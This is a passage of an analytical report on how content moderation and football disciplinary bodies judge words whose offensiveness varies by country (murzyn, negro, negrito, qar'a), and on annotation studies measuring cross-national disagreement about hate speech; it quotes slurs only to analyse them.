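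The Polish case shows what can happen when a word is missing from Meta's list. Before the 2024 European elections, the far-right alliance Confederation posted a meme that used *murzyn*, a word for a Black person, to attack the government's immigration policy. The post received about 170,000 views, and ten users reported it. Meta had considered listing the word in 2023 but decided against it. The company thought that people had historically used the word neutrally, and that its similarity to other words could lead Meta to remove posts wrongly.

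In the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), the majority considered the word a slur. It cited advice from the Polish Language Council, which in 2020 called the word archaic and pejorative, and found it "especially compelling" that Black people in Poland regard the word as harmful. A minority wanted clearer evidence that the word inherently creates exclusion and intimidation. Meta then began reassessing the word.

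Poles disagree about whether *murzyn* is harmful, so a rule that follows Polish usage has to specify whose usage. A poll of all Polish speakers might give a different answer from a poll of Black Poles. The Board's majority gave special weight to the people the word describes. That standard is still local, but it no longer depends only on how the speaker uses the word.

None of these eight cases is a clear example of a reviewer applying the wrong country's meaning. That doesn't show that such errors are rare, because the Board chooses its cases, and it grouped the five posts in the 2026 bundle because they all involved slurs in a self-referential or positive context. The cause of an error can also be hard to find. In the Arabic case, Meta couldn't explain why three moderators had made the same mistake, because it didn't require them to record their reasons.

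### Dialects in Arabic moderation

The evidence of wrong-country errors is better for Arabic. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to review its content moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR's September 2022 report found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user.

BSR suggested two causes related to dialect. Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common than some others and the classifiers had learned from human reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. Hebrew reviewers had an easier job because most Hebrew speakers live in Israel, so someone fluent in the language is also likely to know the context. But Meta had no working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew, and it missed more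 of the harmful posts in that language.

Dialect can't explain the whole gap. BSR also pointed to Meta's rules on terrorist organizations, which affected Palestinians more because Hamas governed Gaza. It presented poor routing as a possible cause that Meta should investigate, and it had no reliable figure for how much content Meta should have removed in either language.

Meta took up the suggestion about routing. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) says it launched a system in November 2024 that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes routing it to moderators likely to understand it. The company expected this to reduce errors but gave no before-and-after figures.

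This system chooses reviewers by the speaker's variety of the language, which is often a better clue to meaning than location. If a Moroccan in Dubai writes in Moroccan Arabic, the dialect suggests a Moroccan reviewer, while the phone's location suggests one from the Gulf. The system helps less with a short post in Modern Standard Arabic, which may contain nothing to show where the writer is from.

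For a CDT report, Elswah interviewed six current and former Arabic moderators, six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at the platforms, and two digital rights advocates. Moderators at Meta and TikTok said they had to judge posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect, and that this often led to errors. One said most of the mistakes came from not understanding the language.

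The moderators also had little time to look anything up. One at TikTok described reviewing about 170 videos a day and deciding on each within 20 seconds to a minute. Six moderators are too few to show how common these errors are, and Elswah spoke to them in spring 2024, before Meta launched its dialect system. But their accounts support BSR's suspicion that fluency in "Arabic" was not enough.

The platforms also differed in how much they localized their policies. X, Meta and YouTube generally used the same policies everywhere. One former employee said that a single policy was simpler, and that a company could make it strict enough to satisfy regulations in a major market such as Europe. Others told Elswah that global rules helped stop governments from dictating what people could post.

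TikTok took a more local approach. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, each with its own slur list, policies and cultural rules:

| TikTok region | Countries |
|---|---|
| MENA 1 | Lebanon, Egypt, Palestine, Syria |
| MENA 2 | Sudan, the Gulf countries, Yemen |
| MENA 3 | Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania, Libya |

Some of these rules had nothing to do with the meaning of words. A woman wearing short sleeves was unacceptable in MENA 2 but acceptable in the other two regions. Elswah's interviewees thought TikTok had adopted local rules to be less restrictive and attract users, but this rule restricted women in the Gulf more than women in Lebanon.

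Moderators who covered more than one region struggled to keep each region's rules separate. Some experienced moderators found the official policies unclear and wrote their own guide for new colleagues. TikTok later merged the first two regions, which put countries with opposite rules on sleeves in the same group.

Even a region can be too large a unit for judging some words. *Qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, though both countries are in MENA 3.

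## The case for judging by who is addressed or by the context a user states

Separate rules for Algeria and Tunisia would solve the problem with *qar'a* as long as Algerians write to Algerians. They would be less useful when an Algerian writes to a Tunisian, who will read the word as "pumpkin".

Some people would judge a remark by who receives it rather than who makes it. An insult hurts the people who read it or whom it describes, and they react to the words as they understand them. If a woman in Madrid takes *vete a fregar* as a sexist jibe, it can hurt her even though the man who wrote it may be excused because he grew up in Quito.

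The audience can matter even when everyone shares a language and a country. The Football Association (FA), which governs English football, charged a manager, George Borg, with shouting "Hitler is going to get you" at opposing supporters in 2014. Borg denied it, but a disciplinary commission found the charge proved, according to the FA's written reasons (2015). Many of the supporters were Jewish, and Borg knew this. An assistant referee who didn't know at the time that many were Jewish just thought it was a strange thing to shout. A moderator who saw only the sentence might have thought the same, and knowing Borg's country wouldn't have helped.

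Supporters of judging by stated context would let a system use only what the text shows and what a user or *deployer* (the business running the system) states. This often fits with judging by audience, since a user can say that a message is for a colleague in Madrid. But a platform that judges by audience may be tempted to work out for itself who the readers are, which supporters of stated context would not allow.

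### Suárez and the word *negro*

Two cases from English football are often cited as clashes between Uruguayan usage and English norms, though only one of them really was.

In October 2011, Luis Suárez, a Uruguayan who played for Liverpool, argued in Spanish with Patrice Evra, a Black French player for Manchester United. Red Flag Flying High's *The FA publish reasons behind the Luis Suarez ban* (2011) reproduces both players' accounts from the commission's decision. Evra said that when he asked why Suárez had kicked him, Suárez replied "because you are black", then said he didn't speak to blacks, and then said *dale, negro, negro, negro*. Suárez said he used *negro* only once, when he asked *¿por qué, negro?* after Evra told him not to touch him, and that he meant it in the friendly way he knew from Uruguay.

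The FA asked two University of Manchester academics, Peter Wade and James Scorer, about the language used. They reported that *negro* is ambiguous everywhere in Latin America. Couples use it affectionately, and it can be a nickname for someone who merely has black hair. The experts concluded that Suárez's version of the exchange would not be offensive in Uruguay, according to extracts quoted in *Suarez, Evra and Reliable Witnesses* (2012) on the Liverpool fan site Empire of the Kop. But Fare network's *FA releases details of investigation into Suárez racism case* (2012) reports that they thought Evra's version would be racially offensive there, partly because the players were quarrelling. In the University of Manchester's *Racism after race?*, Wade later said the claim that *negro* can be neutral or affectionate "is true and it isn't true", because so much depends on tone and context.

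The commission therefore only had to decide what Suárez had said, not whether to apply Uruguayan or English standards, and it believed Evra. It found that Suárez had used *negro* or *negros* seven times, banned him for eight matches and fined him £40,000. It thought even the use he admitted was part of an attempt to wind Evra up, according to extracts posted on a football forum as *FA report on Suarez*.

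The commission still applied English football's rules, which ban insulting words and treat a reference to someone's colour as an aggravating factor. It judged the words objectively, so Suárez's intentions did not affect whether he had broken the rule. Sam Jones, writing on another Liverpool fan site, objected that criminal law normally requires some kind of guilty intent. But a reader replied to Jones by quoting the commission as saying that it would have found the charge proved even if intent had mattered.

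The FA suggested that a first offence might normally deserve a two-match ban, doubled to four because of the reference to colour. It asked for a longer ban because Suárez was famous and had repeated the word, and to deter others. It did not argue that he was a racist, and Evra didn't think he was one. Suárez said he would not use the word again on a football pitch in England, which did not rule out using it among friends in Montevideo.

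Many Uruguayans were unconvinced. The national team's captain, Diego Lugano, said that England was right to fight its racism problem but that the decision had "no solid arguments", Sports Illustrated (2011) reported. Uruguay's national sports director called the punishment absurd and a product of Europe's own problems, according to FourFourTwo's *Uruguay team-mates leap to Suarez's defence*. These objections to the ban are strong if Suárez made the friendly remark he described, but not if he said what the commission found he had said.

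Another objection was about dialect. Evra quoted Suárez as saying *porque tú eres negro*. A reader's comment on Empire of the Kop reproduces an argument by a professor of Spanish from Montevideo, who thought Evra's account couldn't be right because people from Montevideo would say *porque sos negro*. This casts some doubt on the exact words, but Evra may have remembered the meaning and repeated it in his own Spanish.

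The same comment quotes a passage from the decision that complicates judging by the person addressed. Evra said he first understood *negro* as the English N-word and only later came to believe it meant "black". He could have been right that Suárez was being hostile but wrong about how strong the word was. A platform that relied entirely on the target's first reaction would have treated *negro* as the English N-word.

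### Cavani and a friend's nickname

Edinson Cavani's case was a much clearer clash. In November 2020, Cavani, another Uruguayan, scored twice for Manchester United. A close friend, Pablo Fernández, congratulated him on Instagram, and Cavani replied *gracias negrito*. *Negrito* is the diminutive of *negro*, and Fernández, who looks white, told the commission that it had been his nickname all his life. Cavani deleted the post and apologized when he learned how people in England might read it.

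The FA's written reasons (2020) include evidence from David Wood, an expert in Latin American studies. Wood thought that someone who knew South American culture could see that the word wasn't meant to offend, but that English speakers who didn't know the culture would probably take offence.

The FA accepted that Cavani had no racist intent. It based its case on an imagined follower of the Premier League who knew nothing about South American usage or the friendship, and so lacked the knowledge needed to understand the post. The FA was therefore asking the commission to protect readers from a meaning that arose only from translation. Since Cavani admitted the charge, the commission never had to decide whether this imagined follower was a good test, and most of its decision is about the penalty.

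The rules set a normal ban of six to twelve matches. A commission could go as low as three for a breach in writing or through a communication device, if the player didn't mean to offend and couldn't reasonably have known that he would. Cavani had been in England for about two months, spoke no English and had received no media training there. The commission gave him the minimum ban, a £100,000 fine and a compulsory education programme, though it counted his public account with 7.9 million followers against him.

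Uruguay's National Academy of Letters objected that *negrito* isn't offensive in Spanish, according to Global Voices' *English soccer authorities suspend foreign star for a ‘racist’ remark* (2021). The South American football confederation also criticized Edinson Cavani's suspension, as FourFourTwo's *Regulatory commission ‘surprised’ by lack of media training for Edinson Cavani* reported. A person quoted by Goal said that many Afro-Uruguayans prefer to be called *negro*, and that *negrito* is not the Spanish equivalent of the N-word. However, a writer in The Independent who had lived in Argentina for two years found attitudes to race in Argentine and Uruguayan football hard to stomach.

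A third Uruguayan, Rodrigo Bentancur of Tottenham, got a longer ban than Cavani in 2024. In a filmed interview in Spanish, he told a Uruguayan journalist that the cousins of his South Korean teammate Son Heung-min "all look more or less the same". The FA's written reasons rely on a principle that an appeal board set out in 2023 in the case of John Yems, which is that a person's linguistic and cultural background can reduce the penalty but can't stop the conduct from being a breach.

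| Player | Person addressed | Finding on intent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suárez | Evra, an opponent | Meant to wind Evra up | 8 matches, £40,000 |
| Cavani | A friend, by his nickname | Meant no offence | 3 matches, £100,000 |
| Bentancur | A journalist, about a teammate | Meant no offence | 7 matches, £100,000 |

Bentancur faced a ban of at least six matches because he spoke the words instead of writing them. That distinction seems arbitrary, but it is useful to judge the words separately from deciding how to treat the speaker. A platform could hide a post from readers who are likely to misunderstand it, or add an explanation, without giving its author a strike. In Cavani's case, a note saying that *negrito* was the friend's nickname might have helped English readers more than the ban did.

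### The six Rabat factors

International human rights experts have a more detailed way of weighing speakers and audiences. The Rabat Plan of Action, which grew out of workshops organized by the UN human rights office and which experts adopted in Morocco in 2012, sets out a test for when a state should treat speech as criminal incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It has six factors:

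| Factor | What to consider | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation when the speech appeared | Setting |
| Speaker | The speaker's position, especially their standing with the audience | Speaker and audience |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite people; carelessness isn't enough | Speaker |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech was, and its style and arguments | Text |
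| Extent | How public the speech was, how far it spread and by what means | Reach |
| Likelihood | How probable it was that the speech would lead to action against the group, and how soon | Audience and target |

The "speaker" factor concerns a speaker's influence much more than where they learned the language. A party leader who calls for attacks on a minority is more dangerous than an unknown user with the same accent, because more people may obey. Local usage matters mainly for the "context" and "content" factors, since a court must know what a phrase means to the people who hear it to judge how provocative it is.

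The plan also describes incitement as a three-way relationship between the speaker, the audience and the group under attack. This distinction is helpful because "the people addressed" can mean either the audience or the group under attack. A politician at a rally, for example, may address only supporters, while the people in danger are not there.

A state should punish someone only if all six factors indicate incitement. Cavani's post had a huge reach, but he wasn't inciting anybody, so it would clearly fail the test. Suárez's remarks would probably fail too, because he was insulting Evra, not urging others to act against Black people. Platforms and football associations ban many insults that fall below this threshold. They can use the six factors as a checklist, but the test doesn't include a threshold for ordinary abuse.

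### Putting stated context into a policy

A system can use stated context only if it accepts that context as input. A classifier that takes only the text to be judged cannot use it, although its deployer can still specify markets and choose a different threshold or word list for each.

Models that read a policy at run time, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are more flexible because the developer can change the policy from one request to the next. A company that runs a fan forum in Montevideo could add the line "This forum is for readers in Uruguay" to every request. If the company lets users choose an intended audience for a post, its software could add that choice to the request too.

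The policy then needs to say what difference the context makes. A line for *negrito* might read:

*Negrito* and *negrita* should be allowed as nicknames or affectionate forms of address, but using them to demean someone should count as a violation, whatever the stated country. If the use is friendly and the stated audience includes readers outside Latin America, the response should allow the word and suggest an explanatory note. If no audience is stated, the judgment should rest on the text and the conversation.

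Under this approach, a friendly *gracias negrito* should stay up in both Montevideo and Manchester, with a note in Manchester. A hostile use in a quarrel should count as a violation in either place. The stated audience changes only how the platform presents the friendly post, which limits the damage if the user states the audience wrongly.

This approach becomes unwieldy if a developer writes a line for each ambiguous word in each country. Covering 200 words in 20 Spanish-speaking countries would take 4,000 lines, and the model would have to process all of them each time. The developer's software could instead look up the words in a post and insert only the lines that apply, but it would miss any ambiguous word the developer hadn't listed.

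It also matters who states the context. A deployer can state its market once, outside the posts that the model judges. A user who writes "this is normal in my country" inside a post is making a claim on their own behalf. The model can treat that claim as evidence of what the post means, but it shouldn't follow it as an instruction, because then anyone could avoid the policy by making the same claim.

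### Mixed audiences and absent targets

Only some of Cavani's followers understood *negrito* immediately. The FA could justify judging the word by how his English followers would read it, because its job is to look after English football, but a global platform has no such reason to prefer them.

Following the majority of readers would work badly for abuse. If 999 members of a group find a racist joke funny and the one Black member doesn't, the majority's amusement doesn't excuse the joke. If a platform instead removed whatever any substantial group of readers finds offensive, Uruguayans would lose an ordinary nickname because people elsewhere mistranslate it, and speakers of the most widely used languages would set the limits for everyone else.

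It is probably better to give extra weight to the people a remark describes, if they understand what it means. This would protect Evra and allow Fernández's nickname. It also handles the Berlin video better, since the speaker was applying *ibne* to themselves.

But the people a remark describes are often absent when it is made. Son wasn't at Bentancur's interview, and he later said he hadn't realized what was going on. The journalist who heard the remark published it. If the remark had been judged only by the norms of the person addressed, it might have been considered acceptable.

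Son accepted Bentancur's apology, but he couldn't accept it on behalf of everyone else the remark described. Kick It Out, an anti-discrimination group in football, received a significant number of complaints about the remark. A platform can't wait for a whole nationality to react, so it has to predict how its members would take a remark. To do that, it needs its own standard or good evidence about theirs.

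### False statements and silence

Stated context is easy to fake. A harasser in Leeds who is banned from using "Paki" can say the post is for friends in Lahore, which takes even less effort than connecting through a VPN. A deployer has more to lose from a false statement about its market, because it usually has a contract and a product that others can inspect, but the system can infer little about any particular user from the deployer's market.

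The policy can limit what a false statement achieves. It might use the stated country to interpret an ambiguous word, as with *fregar*, but not to excuse a threat or an insult that is clear from the conversation. The harasser could then get away with some ambiguous remarks, but not with telling a British Pakistani to go home.

Missing context is a bigger problem because it is much more common. Few people would fill in a form about their intended audience before posting a joke. When users don't state a context, the system needs a default. If that default is the usual meaning in its training data, most users will be judged by a single standard for the whole language, and only the minority who find the setting will be judged differently.

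The conversation itself can supply some of the missing context. The experts in the Suárez case relied heavily on the fact that the players were arguing, and Cavani's thank-you came with a handshake emoji. A platform can give its classifier this kind of evidence without asking for anyone's nationality by sending it the previous few messages along with the newest one.

An assistant can also ask the user who will read the text. If someone wants help writing *vete a fregar a otro lado*, the assistant can ask this and mention that the phrase may sound sexist in Spain. A classifier that checks millions of finished posts can rarely ask.

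## How far people in different countries disagree about the same words

Asking who will read a text is useful only if readers in different countries would judge it differently. Some clearly would, but writers on this problem tend to pick striking cases such as "Paki", which don't show how often a reader's country changes a harm judgment. To find that out, researchers have to show the same texts to people in several countries. They also need to know how often people within one country disagree, or they may mistake ordinary differences of opinion for national ones.

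### One language, five countries

The most direct test is CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts that Lee and colleagues had people label in Australia, the UK, Singapore, South Africa and the US. The researchers took 980 of the posts from an older collection that mostly reflects North American usage. They collected the other 600, 150 for each country except the US, by searching Reddit and the comments under YouTube news videos for words that local people had listed as hateful.

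The 1,061 annotators had to be nationals and residents of the country they represented, and to have spent most of their lives there. Each post had 25 labels, five per country, which the researchers reduced to one majority label per country.

All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of posts. One country disagreed with the other four on another 25.5%, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18% or so. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average.

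Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, even if nationality has nothing to do with it, so nationality does not necessarily explain all the disagreement between countries on a fifth of posts. To estimate how much disagreement to expect regardless of country, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two panels of five from each post's 25 labels, ignoring country, and took the majority label of each panel. They recorded how often the two panels agreed across the dataset and repeated the process 100,000 times. On average, the mixed panels agreed on about 81% of posts.

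| Panels compared | Agreement | Posts with different labels (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and UK | 83.7% | 260 |
| UK and US | About 82% | 280 |
| Two randomly mixed panels | About 81% | 300 |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% | 335 |
| UK and Singapore | About 77% | 365 |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% | 410 |

Mixed panels disagreed on about 19% of posts, and the average pair of countries disagreed on about 21%. Sorting people by country therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement on average, and about seven for Singapore and South Africa. Australia and the UK disagreed less than the mixed panels did.

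The 56.2% figure seems worse than the others because five panels have more chances to differ than two. If five mixed panels split in the same proportions as the countries did, they would have agreed unanimously on only about 61% of posts.

### Why a clear difference can be small

About two-thirds of the 100,000 random draws fell within 0.8 percentage points (one standard deviation) of their average. Singapore and South Africa's 74% is more than eight standard deviations below that average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

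But the standard deviation depends heavily on the number of posts. With four times as many posts, it would have been about 0.4 points. The average gap of two points would then have been more than five standard deviations instead of under three, even though nobody would have disagreed any more than before. A significance test helps a researcher decide whether country has any effect, but a platform also needs to know how many verdicts would change.

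A difference of two percentage points would mean about 20,000 extra disagreements if a platform reviewed a million posts like these. However, Lee and colleagues looked for contentious posts, and they kept the share of hateful ones in the locally collected part at 40% to 48%. An ordinary feed contains far more posts about everyday topics, which people in all five countries would presumably allow.

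### What a within-country comparison would add

The mixed panels are an imperfect baseline because they include people from different countries. Some of their 19% disagreement may come from nationality, so the two-point figure could be too low.

A better test would compare two panels from the same country. Suppose two panels of Singaporeans agreed with each other on 85% of posts. Singapore's 74% agreement with South Africa would then suggest a large national difference. If the two Singaporean panels agreed on only 76%, nearly all the disagreement with South Africa could be disagreement that also exists among Singaporeans. Lee and colleagues couldn't make this comparison with panels of five, because they collected only five labels per post from each country.

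They measured how much individuals agreed within each country using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The US scored highest at 0.46, while South Africa scored 0.35 and Singapore 0.34. Slightly under half of the countries' labels were "hate", which implies that at these scores two Singaporeans would disagree about roughly a third of posts, and two Americans about just over a quarter.

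Singapore and South Africa had the least internal agreement, and they also agreed least with each other. When a panel is closely divided, replacing one person can reverse its verdict, which may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

Recruitment is another possible cause. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African annotators through one crowdsourcing platform, their Americans through a second and their Singaporeans through a third. Singapore's labels differed most from the rest, but only its annotators came from the third platform. Countries further apart on a standard index of cultural distance tended to agree less, which is some evidence for a cultural explanation. But with only five countries, this pattern depends a lot on Singapore.

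### Sarcasm, opinions and local knowledge

Two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts on which the countries had disagreed and chose the likely reason for each disagreement from a list. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 38% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by "personal bias", which covers annotators' own opinions on divisive topics. Swearing and missing information came next.

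These are guesses by two researchers about what the annotators were thinking, and the researchers agreed only moderately before they discussed their answers. But the list suggests that unfamiliar slurs caused only some of the disagreement. One disputed post asked whether gay people had cards and whether the cards were sparkly. The annotators all knew those words but may have disagreed about whether the joke was hostile.

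Other posts required local knowledge. One mentioned the repeal of 377A, the Singaporean law against sex between men, without explaining it. On average, two countries agreed on 80% of the posts from the older collection but only 76% of the locally collected ones. Agreement was lowest on the Australian posts, averaging 73%. A dataset with more local material might therefore show a larger effect of country.

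Local knowledge doesn't always settle who is right. A post from Singapore complained that Malays were "holier than thou". Most of the Australian and British annotators labelled it hate, but most of the Singaporeans didn't. The Singaporeans may have understood the complaint better, or may have been more used to hearing Malays criticized. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so a panel of five could easily have included none. Lee and colleagues suggest comparing ethnic groups within countries, which would help show whether a "Singaporean" label is mainly the majority's opinion.

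### Offensiveness in 21 countries

A much larger study also found that country had a real but modest effect. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments, including a few obviously harmless ones to check attention, on a five-point scale. Each of the 4,554 comments in the dataset, D3CODE, received ratings from at least three people from each of eight world regions.

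On a scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 4 ("extremely offensive"), the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America. It was 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East and South-East Asian countries that includes China. Ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but the gap between the highest and lowest averages was only 0.39 points, less than a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region.

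Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Country and region together therefore explained about a twelfth of the variation between people.

Moral values explained some of the rest. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm, or about bodily and spiritual purity, gave higher offensiveness ratings. The average level of these concerns in a person's country had no significant effect, although 21 countries are too few to test this well.

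Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. The regions differed less when people had the definition, but still significantly. Clearer instructions seem to remove some of the disagreement but leave much of it.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same data, compared agreement within and between regions, which is close to the baseline that CREHate lacks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Latin Americans scored 0.13 with each other and 0.11 with people elsewhere. The gap was widest for sub-Saharan Africa, at 0.14 against 0.10. In the group that includes China, people agreed no more with each other than with outsiders. All these scores are low, partly because the researchers chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people.

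*GRASP* (2023) applies the same comparison to age and gender. A ratio of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other no more than with everyone else. The ratio was between 0.85 and 1.07 for the three age groups and 1.02 for women. In the later D3CODE paper, it ranged from 1.00 to 1.36 across regions, so region seems to matter more than age or gender. But the highest ratio, 1.46, was for people from various regions who had similarly low scores on a questionnaire about moral values.

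D3CODE is a large study, but it provides limited evidence about disagreement between countries that share a language. Its participants in Egypt, Mexico and China had to be fluent in English, but it was a second language for most of them. The study can't show how Egyptians and Emiratis would judge the same Arabic comment, or how Mexicans and Argentines would judge the same Spanish one.

The responses also suggest that some people guessed. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa. This is probably because native English speakers were more willing to admit it, not because they understood less.

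Davani and colleagues warn that if one group finds more comments offensive than another, it doesn't follow that moderation policies should differ for that group.

### Chatbot answers in the US and India

A third dataset, DICES, contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). In the larger part, DICES-990, raters in the US and India assessed 990 conversations in English. Each conversation received 60 to 70 sets of ratings, compared with the usual three to five.

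*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) measured how much American and Indian raters disagreed among themselves about a chatbot's last response. The raters answered 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems. The average distance between two raters' answers, where 0 means identical answers, was 0.030 for Americans and 0.064 for Indians, so the Indian raters disagreed with each other about twice as much.

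How the raters were recruited may have mattered as much as their country. The researchers used two pools of raters, each with people from both countries. Indians in the first pool had an average distance of 0.045 from each other, almost the same as Americans in the second pool (0.043). The overall difference between the pools was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating each set of raters as typical of its country.

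The 40 raters in one round split almost evenly between "safe" and "unsafe" on about a quarter of the conversations. A panel of three or five would have produced a majority on each of these, but a second panel could easily have reached the opposite verdict.

Individual raters also changed their answers over time. Of the 19 who took part in two rounds, four months apart, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199 out of at most about 25,000. Some of the apparent disagreement between countries may be the same sort of inconsistency.

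The other part of DICES used only American raters. Aroyo and colleagues compared the public's majority verdict with that of Google's trust and safety experts on 350 conversations, and the two differed on 34%. In most of those cases, the expert thought the conversation was unsafe and the public didn't. The 34% isn't directly comparable with the 26% for Singapore and South Africa, because the task was different, but it suggests that a company's choice between experts and the public can matter at least as much as its choice of country.

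### Small averages and divided cases

Three datasets with different scales and methods are hard to compare. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed all three and five others in the same way. They grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They measured how much of the variation between raters the zones could explain, before and after accounting for age, gender and, where the data included it, ethnicity.

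| Dataset | Explained by cultural zone alone | Added by zone after demographics | Items that only one cultural group found unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREHate | 0.4% (not significant) | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| D3CODE | 5.2% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| DICES-990 | 7.6% | 6.5% | 13.1% |

The countries in CREHate may have disagreed despite its low figure. The zones group Australia, the UK and the US together, which hides any differences among them. More importantly, the first two columns measure how readily people call things harmful in general. If Singaporeans and South Africans flagged the same number of posts but chose different ones, country would explain nothing by this measure.

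The last column comes closer to measuring disagreement about particular texts. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their values. They counted an item if one group probably had a majority who found it unsafe and the other three probably did not. One such comment said, with disgust, that it was time for the Catholic Church to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the more secular countries found it offensive, but all five raters from a more traditional group did. Both groups presumably understood the comment, so their disagreement was about norms.

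The figure of about 10% is probably a rough upper estimate for these datasets, because the method can count an item when as few as two of three raters in one group object and nobody in the other groups does. This will sometimes happen by chance. With a stricter cut-off, the share fell to about 3%.

People in different countries can disagree completely about a few words even when country has a very small average effect on judgments. If one post in a thousand contained "Paki" and people in Lahore and Leeds judged those posts in opposite ways, the agreement rate for the whole dataset would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Broad surveys of opinion are therefore a poor guide to how a platform should treat that word. They are more useful for deciding whether every harm judgment needs a country attached. The evidence for attaching one is fairly weak, since knowing a person's country does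 little to predict how they will judge a typical contentious post.

### The gap in Spanish

Lee and colleagues suggested repeating their method in Spanish. The available studies of Spanish answer different questions.

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed judgments of sexism in 6,920 English and Spanish tweets. The annotators came from 45 countries, but the researchers grouped the countries into five large regions. Spaniards were grouped with other Europeans and Mexicans with people from the US, so the results can't show whether annotators from Spain and Mexico disagree.

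Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8% of the variation in judgments to annotators' demographics, but the variances they report seem to support a different breakdown, with about 79% coming from the tweets, 13% from individual annotators and less than 1% from the language. The remaining 8% looks like the random noise that this kind of model assumes. Under either breakdown, the content of a tweet mattered far more than who read it.

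Other Spanish-language datasets include tweets from several countries but lack the mix of annotators needed to compare judgments between countries. Tonneau and colleagues list one with 4,000 tweets from Spain and Latin America, which three Latin Americans labelled for xenophobia. The three annotators agreed 88% of the time, but no Spaniard labelled the same tweets. Annotators also disagree about material from a single country. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026), in *MexHat*, report that annotators' votes differed on about 34% of a collection of videos in Mexican Spanish, most often over whether a video was offensive or harmless.

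*Multi3Hate* (2024) includes Spanish in a comparison between countries, but it also changes the language. The researchers translated the captions of 300 memes from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, then had people in five countries judge them in their own languages. As in CREHate, the countries agreed significantly less than randomly mixed groups did. But a translated caption may be ruder or less funny than the original, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the country from that of the wording. It is better evidence about how jokes are judged after translation than about how much countries that share a language disagree.

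### Three Arabic dialects, judged separately

The most relevant new work on Arabic is MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of each dialect label the comments in that dialect as sexist or not, and kept every individual label.

Bazaid and Zubiaga's pilot shows how hard it is to define a country's annotators. They selected people by country of residence alone, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. These participants included a person of another nationality and a national who had been born and was living outside the region. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required nationality, country of birth and current residence all to match.

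This makes a "Moroccan" label more likely to reflect Moroccan usage, but it also excludes migrants such as the man from Quito. Researchers who define a country by its most settled residents will probably find more agreement than a platform would find among its users there.

The dataset can't show whether the three countries disagree, because each country's annotators judged only comments in their own dialect. If Egyptians labelled more of their comments sexist than Moroccans did, the Egyptian annotators might have been stricter, or the Egyptian comments might have been more sexist.

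Bazaid and Zubiaga found that a model can disagree consistently with local annotators. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, labelled more comments about gender as sexist than the majority of annotators did. The extra comments included religious advice to women about modest dress and neutral debate about the roles of men and women. Giving the model the definition the annotators had used reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. Smaller models that Bazaid and Zubiaga had trained on the annotators' labels made the opposite mistake and missed subtler sexism.

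Whether the model was wrong about modesty advice depends partly on norms. Each dialect's panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on what was sexist towards women. Bazaid and Zubiaga discuss an older dataset, ArMIS, whose three annotators differed in gender and religious belief and also differed systematically in their judgments of misogyny. A comment that most of a Saudi panel accepts may still offend many Saudi women.

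Researchers could use MuDAS to compare countries by asking each panel to label the other two panels' comments, and Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the data could support this. The researchers would have to check that Saudi annotators understood the Moroccan comments, perhaps by asking them to paraphrase each comment before labelling it.

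## Which countries' speech and judgments fill the training data

Few research teams choose annotators as carefully as the MuDAS team did. Many hate speech datasets combine posts from several countries with labels from whoever was available, and a classifier trained on them learns the usage of the countries that supplied the most data.

Tonneau and colleagues tried to find out which countries' speech and judgments fill the training data. They found 143 candidate datasets in eight languages and kept the 75 that were documented, available and about hate speech. Of these, 29 were in English, 12 in Arabic, seven in Spanish and six in Turkish. English is less dominant than in 2016, when it was the only one of the eight languages with a dataset.

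### Where the authors of the posts live

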